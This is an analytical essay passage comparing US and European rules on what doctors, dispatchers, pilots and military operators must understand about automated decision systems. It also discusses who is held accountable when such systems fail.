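Rules partly determine whether an officer checks recent images before approving an attack, or whether a doctor looks into the reasons for a treatment plan. Lawmakers and regulators in the United States and Europe have begun to specify what people must be able to understand about automated advice. Their rules are relevant mainly to the permission claim, because they reflect a view of what operators owe to patients, passengers and the public. That view could be mistaken, so a legal duty does not settle the moral question.

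Most of the rules concern when a system is likely to fail and whether people have a usable basis for judging its output. They seldom require operators to know how the algorithm works.

| Rules | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US exemption for medical software | Health professionals | The basis of a recommendation | Before acting on it |
| EU AI Act | People who oversee high-risk systems | The system's abilities and limits, and what its output means | While the system is in use |
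| European aviation guidance | Pilots and controllers | The system's limits, and enough to judge its output | In training, and when the task allows |
| US weapons directive | Operators and commanders | How the system functions, and its abilities and limits | In training, before use |

### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some programs from the legal definition of a device, including some that support medical decisions. To be excluded, a decision-support program must meet four criteria. Software that analyses medical images fails the first. Under the fourth, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the program's purpose must include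 enabling a health professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them.

Doctors may still use software that they cannot review in this way. The FDA regulates programs outside the exemption as devices, and doctors can use them once the maker has met the FDA's requirements, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). In effect, Congress treated the doctor's review and the FDA's oversight as alternatives. The Toronto radiotherapy software works from patients' scans, so in the United States it would fail the exemption's first criterion no matter how well oncologists understood its plans.

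The fourth criterion also depends on what the maker designs the program to do, so the program does not become a device even if a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading the reasons.

The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that makers state the program's intended use, the patients it is for and the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. If a program recommends half the usual dose of a drug because of a patient's kidney results, the doctor can check that the results are recent. The doctor may also learn from the description that the developers tested the program on very few people over 80. If the patient is 86, that is a good reason to be cautious, even if the doctor doesn't know how the program calculated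 the dose.

The new guidance is also less strict about software that offers a single recommendation. CITI Program, a training provider, notes that there is sometimes one best next step, and that makers now have less reason to add options just to satisfy the rules. This change is sensible, but a doctor who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with, so the basis the software gives for its recommendation matters more.

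In its 2022 guidance, the FDA excluded software for time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which covers the kind of support a program gives. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA has moved this limit to the fourth criterion. CITI Program explains that the FDA did so because clinicians in a hurry lack the time to review the basis of a recommendation. If two programs explain their recommendations equally well, only the one for routine appointments might therefore qualify for the exemption. The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is.

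Covington points out that the FDA has not defined "time critical", but one of the FDA's examples suggests a broad meaning. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the FDA as saying that software predicting the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours is still a device. A doctor with such a prediction may have hours to think, far longer than a pilot has after a collision warning.

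### The EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that sets priorities for dispatching ambulances, but not software that only allocates handbags to shops.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The developer must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and the known circumstances in which it could cause harm. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain individual outputs only "where applicable", so Article 13 does not require every system to provide such explanations.

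Article 14 requires the developer to enable the people who oversee the system to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations", interpret the output correctly, notice malfunctions, and override or stop the system. Suppose ambulance software ranks a caller with chest pain below one with a broken leg. The dispatcher needs to know what the ranking means, and it would help to know that the software does badly when callers speak little of the local language. The dispatcher could then ask the caller with chest pain another question and change the order. Knowing the mathematical weights behind the ranking would probably not help during the call.

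The developer must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This safeguard is modest because people who know about a risk may still skip checks, as Wu and colleagues found among users of coding agents. The Act helps more by requiring the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a dispatcher who knows the software's limits may still act too late if they have to ask a supervisor before changing the order.

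Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives some people affected by a high-risk system's output a right to an explanation. Someone refused a loan, for example, could ask the bank what part the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. To answer, the bank may need to know more about why the system produced that result than its staff needed to know to oversee it.

Articles 13 and 14 are law but do not apply yet. Amendments postponing them were in force by the end of July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems had been due to comply from 2 August 2026.

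### European aviation

The AI Act leaves most of the detail for aviation to that industry's own rules. Under the objectives in 2024 guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, developers should work out which outputs need an explanation and give one that helps the pilot or controller judge whether the output is appropriate. The explanation's detail and timing should suit the user's work, and users should be able to ask for more.

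For a conflict ten minutes away, a controller might see a recommended turn and the distance at which the aircraft will pass, and open an explanation if the turn looks odd. A pilot with 30 seconds to respond might see only the instruction. Adjusting the detail to the time available would allow systems like ACAS X, which chooses its instructions using a table of numbers that no pilot could follow.

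In a 2026 paper, EASA describes transparency as the information people need to understand a system's intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. The assumptions are particularly useful to an operator. A controller who knows that the software assumes aircraft will turn within ten seconds can see that its advice may fail when a crew is slow to answer the radio.

EASA opened its first regulatory proposal on AI for consultation in November 2025 (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that teams with them (Level 2), and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to adapt the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would classify systems by their authority and adjust its requirements to their effect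 on safety. EASA's slides about the proposal list overreliance among the human-factors objectives. This seems right, because displays, workload and training all affect how carefully people check.

The proposal covers data-driven AI, which learns from examples. Classical planners such as MAPGEN use symbolic AI, an older branch that works from explicit facts and rules. EASA has proposed adding symbolic AI to its technical guidance, along with Level 3 systems, whose users may be far away or absent during the operation. If nobody is watching, an on-screen explanation would be of little use, so people would have to understand the system's limits before it started, as Perseverance's operators do with the Onboard Planner.

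### Weapons and military planning in the United States

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate".

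The directive is more specific about understanding. Displays must be "readily understandable to trained operators" and should make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. Training must ensure that operators and commanders understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. This last condition is hard to meet because an enemy, unlike bad weather, will look for weaknesses that the training did not cover.

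The directive also requires appropriate technologies and data sources that are "explainable by relevant personnel". Those people could be engineers, so the operator who launches a weapon might not be able to explain it. Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, senior officials must verify that the displays and training are good enough, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive that review if there is an urgent military need.

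These rules may not cover much of the software that plans attacks. The directive covers only weapon systems, so a program that only drafts courses of action for a commander, like those in the Air Force's DASH experiments, could fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the directive should cover software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drones and munitions that carry out the attack. But its proposed definition includes only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A program that waits for a commander's approval would not clearly qualify, even if the commander approved every plan within seconds.

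In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The update must respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy that military AI should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, a list that does not include explainability. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, which an operator may be able to do without knowing why the system made a particular choice. The memorandum also calls for training on what current AI can and cannot do.

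Corrective action is a weak safeguard for a single irreversible decision. Monitoring lets an operator turn round a supply convoy that has taken the wrong road, but after a missile has hit the wrong building, it can only help prevent the next mistake.

### Accountability for what operators cannot check

Duties like these can leave operators answerable for faults they had no way to find. Suppose the ambulance dispatcher has completed the training, knows the software's listed limits and has the authority to change its rankings. The software relies on an old address, the dispatcher has 20 seconds and no other record to check, and an ambulance goes to the wrong street. An investigator could still write that a trained person approved the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely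 controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

EASA says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. In its 2026 paper, it calls for a clear and workable role, with training, alerts and the means to override the system and recover. The FDA continues to regulate software whose basis doctors cannot review, and the AI Act places duties on developers and the organisations that use their systems, as well as on overseers. These approaches are reasonable for prevention because they give work to people with the time and expertise to do it. They are less help to the dispatcher after an accident, because the division of duties does not determine how people will assign blame.

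The military places more emphasis on the people who use the software. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with "the human operator and the chain of command". Including the chain of command is important because senior officers decide how many targets a unit must review and how quickly. The official's position also rules out blaming the software. But an officer who fully understands the system's limits may still have no way to learn that a database is out of date, as reportedly happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

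The official also told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator has always been in the loop. The 2023 text does not support this. It defines autonomous weapons as ones that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" and sets out how officials can approve them. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to accountability and other concerns.

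NOTUS reports that senators proposed adding to the annual defence bill a ban on using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Unlike the directive, the ban would clearly apply to planning software. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing the human role into law. But the senators' text did not describe what the judgment should involve. If the law required an officer to compare each target with a recent image, and commanders had to allow time for this, it would be fair to blame an officer who skipped it. Without such a standard, officers may not learn what they should have checked until a strike has gone wrong.
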